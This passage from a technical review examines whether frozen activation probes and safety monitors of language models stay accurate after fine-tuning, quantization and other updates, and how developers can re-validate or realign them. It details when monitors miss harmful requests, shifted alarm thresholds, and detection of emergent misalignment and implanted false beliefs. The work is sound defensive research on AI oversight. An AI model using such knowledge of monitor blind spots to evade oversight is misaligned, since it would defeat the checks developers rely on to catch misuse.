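When fine-tuning rotates the difference between two groups, how much worse the old probe separates them than a new one would depends on the noise. In an invented example, a probe has weights (1, 0), and the groups differ by (1, 0) before fine-tuning and by (1, 0.58) afterwards, a rotation of 30°. The spread along the probe's weights is 0.5 both times, so the old probe's d′ stays at 2. The best new probe can also use the second direction, and how much it gains depends on the spread in that direction.

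| Spread in the second direction | d′ of old probe | d′ of best new probe | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.02 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.31 | 87% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 6.11 | 33% |

The middle row has equal noise in both directions and reproduces the cosine formula. The distilled models look more like the top row, where the safety direction turns towards directions in which prompts already vary a lot for other reasons. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from four averages (p = 0.035), and the chat models differed from the formula sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. The bottom row shows the opposite case, in which the old monitor works as well as before but a new one would be far better. The angle is 30° in all three rows, so a developer can't infer accuracy from it and has to measure accuracy directly.

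### Harm and the appearance of harm

A probe could also keep working after an update because it detects something simple that training is unlikely to change, such as alarming words. To test this, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. On XSTest, the best of them, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the probes on the base models, so the probes clearly used more than wording there.

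On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, while the probes scored from 0.669 for Llama-3.1-8B, a lead of only 0.03, to 0.840 for Qwen2.5-32B. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, they flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts, so a fixed alarm threshold can fail even when the AUC holds. The probes that still worked after the update were partly detecting the appearance of harm, and a probe for a subtler property might not transfer as well.

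### Reinforcement learning

An early run of the same project included models trained from these bases by reinforcement learning alone, which barely changed them. Their activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's on the same prompts, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models, and the probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main results because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works on a changed model.

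Other reinforcement learning does affect probes. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested a probe that identifies which of several attributes a prompt has assigned to an item. They applied it to a version of OLMo-3 7B as it learned to code by reinforcement learning with no supervised stage. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. They caution that this comparison does not show how much of the loss came from rotation and how much from lost information. Choosing the right attribute from many is also harder than separating two classes, so this probe had less room for error than a typical monitor.

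### The position a monitor reads

In a language model, the activation at each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If a prompt contains a text followed by a question about it, the model forms its answer at the last token. A monitor can apply a probe to the tokens of the text or to that last token, and this choice greatly affects how well the probe keeps working after post-training.

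Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested how well probes transfer between the base and post-trained versions of six models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The probes classified German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries as written by a person or an AI. Laubrock trained a probe on one version of a model, tested it on the other, and compared its d′ with that of a probe trained and tested on the same version.

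The average loss at the tokens of the text was at most 0.15 at every depth. Many of these probes had nearly perfect scores, which would hide a small loss, so the chat messages are the best test. Probes on the chat messages had a d′ of 1.30 to 2.48, and the largest loss for any model was 0.16. A loss of that size would lower the AUC of a probe with a d′ of 2 from 0.921 to about 0.903.

At the last token, the loss in d′ grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe with a d′ of 3, a loss of 0.7 would reduce the AUC from 0.983 to 0.948, and a loss of 1.9 would reduce it to 0.78. In four of the six model families, new probes at the last token also did worse after post-training, on at least one kind of text, so some information had moved and also become harder to read. A fully frozen monitor could do worse than these figures suggest, because Laubrock rescaled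 each version's activations using that version's own statistics before applying the probe.

Swapping activations between versions of a model showed why fine-tuning affects the last token more. When asked directly, the base version of Apertus 1.5 8B identified AI-written textbook summaries somewhat better than chance (d′ = 0.43), but after supervised fine-tuning it performed at chance (−0.04). Laubrock replaced the fine-tuned model's activations halfway through the network with the base model's. Doing this at the summary's tokens had almost no effect (−0.11), but doing it at the tokens after the summary, where the prompt asks the question, restored the base model's performance (0.41). By that depth, fine-tuning had changed how the model represents the text much less than how it uses the text to answer.

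A fixed probe is only relatively safe on the tokens of the text, because fine-tuning can change their activations too. In the lower layers of Apertus, these activations accounted for up to about 60% of the difference between the two versions. Fine-tuning also changed how OLMo 2 7B represents negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The base model judged these poorly. Inserting the fine-tuned model's layer 12 activations into it, for the statement alone, produced 82% of the improvement that fine-tuning gave.

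Laubrock isolated the cause more directly by fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 extra examples with questions about who had written a news article. The table gives the loss of d′ for probes at the last token, in the upper third of the network.

| Extra examples | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Correct labels | 2.09 | 1.19 |
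| Labels based on how formal the text is | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Random labels | 0.86 | 0.97 |

At the tokens of the text, the loss was at most 0.02, apart from one value of 0.15. New probes fitted at the last token worked about as well as in the base model, so the loss there was readout misalignment, which refitting can fix. The loss was greatest when the model learned to make the same judgement as the probe. By analogy, a harmfulness monitor that reads the last token may be most at risk when the developer trains the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests, although nobody tested this case.

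Tsatsos's results fit this pattern. Those probes averaged activations over the last eight tokens of a prompt with no question after it and no chat formatting, so their input was mostly the text. A monitor on a deployed chat model often uses activations at the markers that follow the user's message. Minder and colleagues found many of the features that looked new after chat training at those markers.

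Reading the text is not always possible, because a token early in a request carries no information about what comes later, and a monitor for deception in the model's answer has to read tokens where the model is forming that answer. Probes may also have transferred easily because the task was easy. In Laubrock's experiments, a classifier that used only word frequencies separated the chat messages better than the typical probe (a d′ of 1.73 compared with a median of 1.35). Changing the text also reduced performance more than changing the model. Probes trained on newspaper segments ranked chat messages in the wrong order in the same Gemma 3 models, with a median d′ of about −0.5.

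### Probes carried forward through pretraining

A developer might also want to fit a probe early in pretraining and keep it until the end. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* to avoid running slow benchmarks at every checkpoint. Their probes predict whether the model will solve a given problem in mathematics, coding, reasoning or general knowledge.

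They compared two probe designs. The submodel probe is a small transformer that takes in the main model's activations layer by layer, and the LoRA probe is an adapter on the main model's own weights.

| Probe and model | Trained at step | AUC at that step | AUC at final checkpoint | AUC of latest probe at final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submodel, OLMo-3 7B | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 | 0.778 |
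| LoRA, OLMo-3 7B | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
| Submodel, Apertus-8B | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 | 0.786 |

The submodel probe lost little over more than a million further steps, while the LoRA probe lost most of its advantage over chance. Liu and colleagues explain that an adapter becomes obsolete as the weights it corrects change, whereas activations change more smoothly. They also conclude that the relation between activations and success is an invariant property of the architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because the submodel probe may mainly detect how hard a problem is, and hard problems tend to stay hard throughout training.

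A test with a damaged model supports that objection. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one checkpoint, which cut its average score on the problems from 0.50 to 0.29. A submodel probe fitted before the damage still ranked the problems almost as well (an AUC of 0.760 instead of 0.789), but its predicted average fell only from 0.52 to 0.46, less than a third of the actual decline.

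This is weak evidence about activation monitors. Linear probes did poorly on the task even when the checkpoint didn't change, with an average AUC of 0.581, so there was little accuracy to transfer. The earliest probe also comes from step 200,000, long after the largest reorganisation of Pythia's features, and a probe fitted before such a reorganisation could do much worse.

### Models fine-tuned to hold new beliefs

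Researchers sometimes give a model a false belief by fine-tuning it on invented documents, such as news articles about a company that does not exist. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that this can also make a model treat unrelated fiction as real. After such training, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%.

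They compared two ways of adding the documents. Native training fits a LoRA adapter to the post-trained model. Grafting fits the adapter to the base model and then adds it to the post-trained one, which disturbs other beliefs less than native training does. They also fitted truth probes to the original model, using 1,600 true and false statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. The table gives the probes' AUC, averaged over four sets of invented documents.

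| Model | What the probe separates | Original | After grafting | After native training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | True and false statements | 0.978 | 0.949 | 0.899 |
| Qwen3-14B | Real and unreal people, places and things | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | True and false statements | 0.982 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Real and unreal people, places and things | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

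The general test alone would have made the Qwen probe look more reliable than it was. The probe had an AUC of 0.90 on ordinary facts but was not far above chance at telling real things from unreal ones. The decline on ordinary facts was consistent across three seeds, with native training on one set of documents giving AUCs of 0.83 to 0.84.

A fall in AUC means something different here, because the fine-tuning changed what the model treats as true. If the model now represents the Tyrell Corporation as real, a probe that classifies it as real is working correctly, even though this is scored as an error because the company is fictional. Qwen's results after further training are consistent with this interpretation. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned the natively trained models again on ordinary-looking answers, to hide the behaviour that the documents had taught. Qwen's stated belief in made-up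 things then dropped from about 60% to 12%, and the frozen probe's AUC for distinguishing real from unreal things rose to 0.91, above its original value.

Llama fits this pattern less well. After native training, its stated belief in made-up things rose from about 21% to 71%, yet the probe ranked real things above unreal ones almost as well as before. But the average gap between the probe's scores for real and made-up things shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points, a change that its AUC on real and unreal things mostly did not reflect.

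## Re-validating and repairing monitors after a model update

Measuring how often routine updates make a monitor stale requires testing more than a handful of them. Duan froze linear probes on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and scored them again after twelve kinds of update. Five quantized the model. Three added a LoRA adapter, one each for general instructions, safety, and removing personal information. Three more merged those adapters into the weights, and one trained a safety adapter with QLoRA.

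The probes monitored for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information in the prompt, and requests that the model should refuse. Each read the final token of the chat-formatted prompt. Duan trained them at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the data. Duan excluded three quantization formats with no public Gemma checkpoint, which left 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subset, called "cells" in the paper.

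| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

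Quantization barely affected the probes, and merging an adapter made no difference. All 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from eight trained adapters, four per model, so they are weaker evidence than 1,680 independent results would be. But Duan retrained the safety adapter with other seeds and found similar losses.

The monitors differed as much as the updates did. The last column below applies the rotation formula for probes, which multiplies d′ by cos θ, to the two medians in each row.

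| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Rotation that would cause the median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 47° |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 28° |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 28° |
| Requests to refuse | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 23° |

These figures include quantization, which caused only 16 large drops in total. After fine-tuning alone, at least 82% of the personal-information cells had a large drop, compared with at most 12% of the refusal cells. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to remove personal information, which may partly explain the difference. But in a later test of three updates, the personal-information probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 after each one, including safety training.

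Duan also trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The fine-tuned models therefore still represented what the probes were trained to detect, and most of the loss came from readout misalignment. But refitting recovered only about half of the loss in the reinforcement-learning run that Ravulapalli and Chadha studied.

### Why other studies found almost no loss

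Tsatsos found losses of at most 0.011 on XSTest, even in models fine-tuned on 800,000 examples. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found even smaller changes in AUC. They tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 updates between public checkpoints, two of them on a second dataset. The three studies differ in several ways:

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim |
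|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | LoRA and QLoRA on chat models | Base models to distilled and chat models | Public releases and post-training steps |
| Tokens read | Last token of the chat format | Average of last 8 tokens of raw prompt | Average of all prompt or user-message tokens |
| Layer | Six fixed layers, counted equally | Best layer in the old model | Best layer in the old model |
| AUC before | 0.85 to 0.99 (medians) | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.99 |
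| Change in AUC | Median −0.037 for LoRA | −0.011 to +0.027 | At most 0.006 either way |

Shire and Kim's results are direct evidence that the layer matters. The largest loss across all the layers they tested was 0.106, compared with 0.006 at the layer they had chosen in advance. Weaker regularization of the probe's weights raised the largest loss to 0.157. But layer choice is unlikely to explain everything, because in eight of ten comparisons the loss was below 0.05 at every layer.

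Token position probably matters too. Duan read the last token of the chat format, close to where Laubrock found that probes transfer worst. In a small check by Duan, probes on the model's response lost 0.082, compared with 0.030 for probes on the prompt.

The task is another likely cause, since neither of the studies with small losses monitored personal information. In work on privacy guardrails cited by Shire and Kim, Das and Fioretto found that their probes lost accuracy at most layers between Qwen2.5-7B and its chat version. Shire and Kim's harmful-prompt probe had a slightly higher AUC after the same update.

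Using XSTest does not by itself make a probe stable, although Duan's most stable monitor and Tsatsos's probes both use it and its prompts might be easy to track. Bakker and Louizos, also cited by Shire and Kim, found that XSTest probes on Qwen2.5 models lost 5 to 10 points of AUC, averaged over layers, after LoRA training on refusals.

Some of the difference between Duan's monitors also comes from their different accuracy before the update. A 47° rotation would explain the median loss for personal information but would lower the refusal monitor's accuracy by only 0.040, too little to count as a large drop. The rest of the difference suggests that fine-tuning disturbed the personal-information probes more.

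The largest rotation Tsatsos measured, 35°, would explain only about half of the median loss for personal information. Either that concept rotates further, or fine-tuning also changes the activations in ways the formula ignores, such as adding variation along the probe's weights. Duan suggests that narrow properties like personal information may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning shifts these directions more easily.

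This reconciliation is inference, except for the effect of layers. One could test it by running Duan's four monitors on the same updates and changing only the layer rule or the tokens they read.

### Why AUC is not enough

A deployed monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold, but AUC does not depend on any threshold. Suppose that scores for harmless requests have a mean of 0, scores for harmful requests have a mean of 2, and both follow bell curves with a spread of 1. With a threshold of 2.33, the monitor flags 1% of harmless requests (its false-positive rate) and 37% of harmful ones (its recall). If an update then moves every score by the same amount, both rates change:

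| Change in every score | AUC | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | 1.0% | 37% |
| Lowered by 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.24% | 20% |
| Raised by 0.5 | 0.921 | 3.4% | 57% |

After the downward shift, the monitor misses nearly half of the harmful requests it used to catch. A developer who tracks only false alarms might think the monitor had improved. Lowering the threshold to 1.83 restores the original detection and false-alarm rates.

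Shifts like this occur in real updates. Shire and Kim set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the old model and left it unchanged for the new model. In 10 of their 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by more than half. When Mistral-7B v0.1 became a chat model, the rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%. Between two versions of the chat model, recall fell from 74% to 37%, while AUC moved only from 0.978 to 0.973. None of the 18 comparisons met Duan's criteria for staleness.

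Eight of the ten large increases came from nine tests in which every update started from a base model and both the old and new models read prompts without a chat format. Of the nine updates that mostly started from chat models and used the proper format, three changed the rate by a factor of two or more. A developer of chat models would probably see a proportion closer to three in nine.

Most of these changes were a shift and a stretch of the scores. Shire and Kim rescaled the old scores for harmless prompts to match the mean and spread of the new ones, then calculated the resulting false-positive rate. In 90% of 63 tests, the actual change was within a factor of 1.5 of the calculated one.

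AUC can also understate a loss of separation. In Duan's benchmark, the median AUC of the harmful-request probes fell by only 0.024, but their median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The recall figure is imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to only one or two prompts.

### Predicting which monitors will fail

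Duan also built a predictor that estimates how much AUC a monitor will lose before anyone tests the updated model. Its inputs include the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes lie in the old activations. For a type of update missing from its training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For an unseen model, the gain was small (0.67 versus 0.64), and the predictor had only two models to learn from.

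Checking the 30% of cells with the highest predicted risk found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. This could help a company that serves hundreds of customer adapters decide which monitors to test first. A developer with a few monitors can test them all, since each test only requires running some prompts through the new model.

### Realigning activations without labels

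To repair a probe, Duan runs unlabelled prompts through both the old and new models and fits a linear map A that estimates the old activation from the new one, x′. The old probe then scores Ax′, much as a brain-computer interface's decoder can work on realigned recordings.

In a test of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Duan used a lenient standard, counting a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. The best results were well above that standard, with personal-information probes returning to between 0.853 and 0.861 (originally 0.855) and harmful-request probes to between 0.954 and 0.958 (originally 0.951). Maps fitted to shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depends on matching each prompt with itself.

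Realignment effectively creates a new probe with weights Aᵀw, just as an affine map gives a transferred dictionary its encoders. If the map is fitted by least squares, this is the same as training a new probe to reproduce the old probe's scores on the same prompts. Those scores serve as the labels, so no others are needed, but the new probe tends to copy the old one's mistakes. If the old probe flags harmless questions about poisons, the new one probably will too.

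Realignment also leaves several things uncertified:

- **The alarm threshold.** Shire and Kim realigned 27 probes with a regularized linear map, and in all 27 the false-positive rate ended up more than a factor of 1.5 from its target. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the space, this happened in 13 of 27.
- **The best available accuracy.** Shire and Kim describe another study in which realignment closed much of the gap to a refitted probe, but sometimes stopped short of it or did worse than leaving the probe alone.
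- **Changes in what the model believes.** The map treats every difference between the models as something to undo. After the false-document training that Nutter and colleagues studied, a truth probe realigned on prompts about the invented facts would learn to report what the old model believed.
- **Inputs unlike the fitting prompts.** A probe on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights. A thousand ordinary prompts cannot determine all of them, and the directions they leave open may matter for rare kinds of misuse.

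A developer therefore has to test a realigned probe on labelled examples, like any other new probe.

### A re-validation procedure

Duan recommends re-validating monitors after any fine-tuning, and Shire and Kim recommend measuring the false-positive rate again after every update. Combining their advice with standard sampling calculations gives a procedure like this:

1. **Save the old model's results.** Keep the test prompts, their labels, the old scores, and the old activations at the monitor's layer. For 5,000 prompts and 4,096 numbers per activation, the activations take about 40 megabytes at 16 bits. Keeping the old checkpoint as well makes it possible to add prompts later.
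2. **Test after any change to the weights or to what the model reads.** Fine-tuning calls for the full procedure, while quantization may need only a spot check. A new chat template or default system prompt should also trigger a test, since either changes the activations for the same user message.
3. **Measure the false-positive rate at the current threshold.** Run harmless prompts that resemble the monitor's normal traffic through the new model and count the alarms.
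4. **Measure recall and AUC on labelled cases, some of them newly written.** Old test prompts can end up in training data. Shire and Kim found 763 of theirs in conversations that they had used for safety fine-tuning.
5. **Choose the repair.** If AUC held but the alarm rates moved, reset the threshold. If AUC fell, refit the probe with labels or realign it, and then reset the threshold.
6. **Test the repaired monitor on prompts that played no part in the repair.**

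The test is needed even after a short training run. In Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments on Mistral-7B, the false-positive rate was furthest from its target after only 25 steps. Fine-tuning on safety data caused five to seven times as much error, on a log scale, as fine-tuning on general instructions, although they trained each adapter only once.

Monitors can need re-validation even when the old and new models are very similar overall. The false-positive rate roughly tripled between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, although CKA, a measure of similarity between two sets of activations, was at least 0.993 at every layer tested. By contrast, changing the type of GPU in a control test changed the false-positive rate by less than 0.3% of its value.

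The number of prompts depends on the required precision. To estimate a rate p within a margin m with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / m²

independent examples.

| Quantity | Expected value | Margin, in percentage points | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.5 | 1,500 harmless |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.2 | 9,500 harmless |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.05 | 15,300 harmless |
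| Recall | 50% | 10 | 96 harmful |
| Recall | 50% | 5 | 385 harmful |

The recall figures apply to each type of harm separately. A monitor can keep its average recall while losing most of its ability to catch one type.

To reset a monitor's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, the developer scores 1,000 harmless prompts with the new model and uses the tenth-highest score as the threshold. In nine tests on seven updates, Shire and Kim found that this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. A single reset is less exact, with a 95% chance that the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% when using 1,000 prompts, or between about 0.7% and 1.3% when using 5,000.

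A reset does not guarantee the old recall. For the first Mistral update, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset.

The harmless prompts also have to match those the monitor will receive. When Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. Unlabelled live traffic is a risky substitute because its share of harmful prompts can change. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same percentile of traffic. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the monitor missed many more harmful prompts.

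### Monitors built on dictionary features

A monitor that reads a dictionary feature needs the same tests as a probe and several more. An update can push a weak but useful signal below the feature's cutoff, where the feature outputs exactly zero and no alarm threshold can recover the signal. In a TopK dictionary, a feature can also switch off because other features became stronger. The developer should therefore record the feature's value before the cutoff is applied, and how often the feature activates on harmless and harmful text.

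The developer should also measure FVU separately on dangerous requests, because an average over general text barely reflects them. Quantization requires more caution with dictionaries than with probes. Duan cites earlier work in which compression damaged dictionary features while perplexity stayed stable.

Realignment can help because the old encoder, like a probe, can take the realigned activations Ax′ as input. A developer who trains a new dictionary instead has to match the monitored feature to its counterparts in the new dictionary, using dictionaries trained from other seeds as a control, and check the feature's description against new examples. Combining several related features, or fitting a small classifier to them, would make the monitor less dependent on any single match.

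*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) adapts the model to a frozen dictionary instead of the reverse. The method inserts the dictionary's reconstructions into the model and trains LoRA adapters to make its predictions resemble those of the original model. This removed 30% to 55% of the extra loss caused by the reconstructions. It would not repair a stale monitor, at least for the public Gemma dictionaries, because the adapters change only the layers after the dictionary, so the features are still computed from the same activations.

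### Using drift as a warning

Drift itself can also be monitored. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* uses it to detect emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Testing for this behavior directly every few training steps takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write many answers and another model has to grade them.

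The method fixes seven directions in the original model, for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, the researchers pair 30 questions with five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it. The trait direction dₜ is the normalized difference between the average activations. Every ten training steps, they run 115 neutral prompts and calculate how far the average activation h̄ has moved along each direction:

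Δsₜ = (h̄_now − h̄_start) · dₜ

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then predicts the share of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. The researchers train it on fine-tuning runs whose outcomes they have measured. It raises an alarm when the predicted share exceeds 6%.

Tests of the method covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets that were not in the forest's training data. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous by the 6% standard. The table compares the method with monitors that use other inputs.

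| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Changes along the seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Total size of the drift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features of a small SAE | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor's performance depended on the choice of directions. With seven directions for style, such as humour and formality, it missed 37% of dangerous checkpoints. In another test, the researchers trained models on either reckless or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. The size of the drift alone would have been misleading in Llama 3.1 8B, where training on sensible answers produced 72% as much drift as training on reckless ones, but the predicted share of misaligned answers was only 21% as high.

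The method gives little advance warning. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the model crossed the 6% threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. It is mainly useful for deciding which checkpoints need the full behavioural test.

This monitor can also become unreliable when the model or training method changes. It missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints when applied without adjustment to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. On Qwen 2.5 14B, a forest trained on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, and retraining it on data from that model reduced the miss rate to 16%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration did not make it reliable.

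### Fine-tuning that preserves features

A developer can also try to limit drift during training. Ning, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Features*, do this in language models with a frozen dictionary, as the CLIP experiments did for images. Their aim is to stop a model from forgetting old tasks as it learns new ones. For each feature, they measure the average change in its activation,

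Δᵢ = mean of |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)|

and add a penalty to the training loss, where m is the number of features:

(β/m) Σᵢ pᵢ max(0, Δᵢ − ε)²

The weight pᵢ is high for features to preserve, and changes smaller than the budget ε incur no penalty. Another term requires some change in the features that the new task uses.

One version stores no old examples and preserves the features that the new task does not use. Another stores 200 sequences from each earlier task and preserves all features on those sequences. Ning and colleagues trained Gemma-2 9B on eight tasks in a row. By the end, ordinary fine-tuning had kept an average of 69% of the score the model reached just after learning each task. The version without stored examples kept 93%, the version with them kept 97%, and a standard method that protects individual weights kept 90%.

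Ning and colleagues measured task performance rather than monitor accuracy, and their design may suit monitors poorly. In the version without stored examples, they set the budget at the 90th percentile of the drift caused by ordinary fine-tuning, so most features could drift as usual without penalty. That version also lets the features used by the new task change freely. In safety training, those would probably include the harmful-request features that a misuse monitor reads. Adding the monitored features to the preserved set by hand might help, but the experiments did not test this.

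The penalty also cannot protect anything the dictionary doesn't describe. Public dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct explained only about 57% of the variance in Ning and colleagues' data, so the researchers had to train their own.

### What developers have published

Developers have published more about building probes than about maintaining them, and none is known to have publicly committed to retraining or re-testing probes for every release. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes training probes on the activations of the model they will monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers choose the alarm threshold on validation prompts, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests. Using the same method for the next model would mean training a new probe. The only changes in conditions the researchers test are in the input, such as longer prompts,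 multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks.

Training probes on long prompts costs more than ten times as much as training them on short ones, with similar results, so researchers developed probe designs that learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. Cheaper training should also make it easier to replace a probe at each model release.

Labelled text written for one model can be reused with another. In a study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, testers attacked Claude 3.5 models, while the probes used Claude 3 Sonnet. After an update, a developer can likewise run saved conversations through the new model and fit a probe to its activations. The set still needs fresh cases, because attacks written for the old model may not represent the ones that work on the new one.

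Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines classifiers that use little compute, which screen all traffic, with one that uses more and examines whatever they flag. The researchers also trained linear activation probes for this kind of screening. Their production system refused 0.036% of real traffic, according to the paper. Estimating a rate that low to within half its value would take about 43,000 harmless exchanges, compared with 1,500 for a 1% rate.

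Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains that the screening stage can produce more false positives because a flagged exchange goes to the stronger classifier instead of being refused. This would soften only some effects of a stale probe. If an update raised the probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15%, users might notice little, but the stronger classifier would have about 15 times as many harmless exchanges to check. If an update halved the probe's recall, the stronger classifier would never see the exchanges the probe missed.
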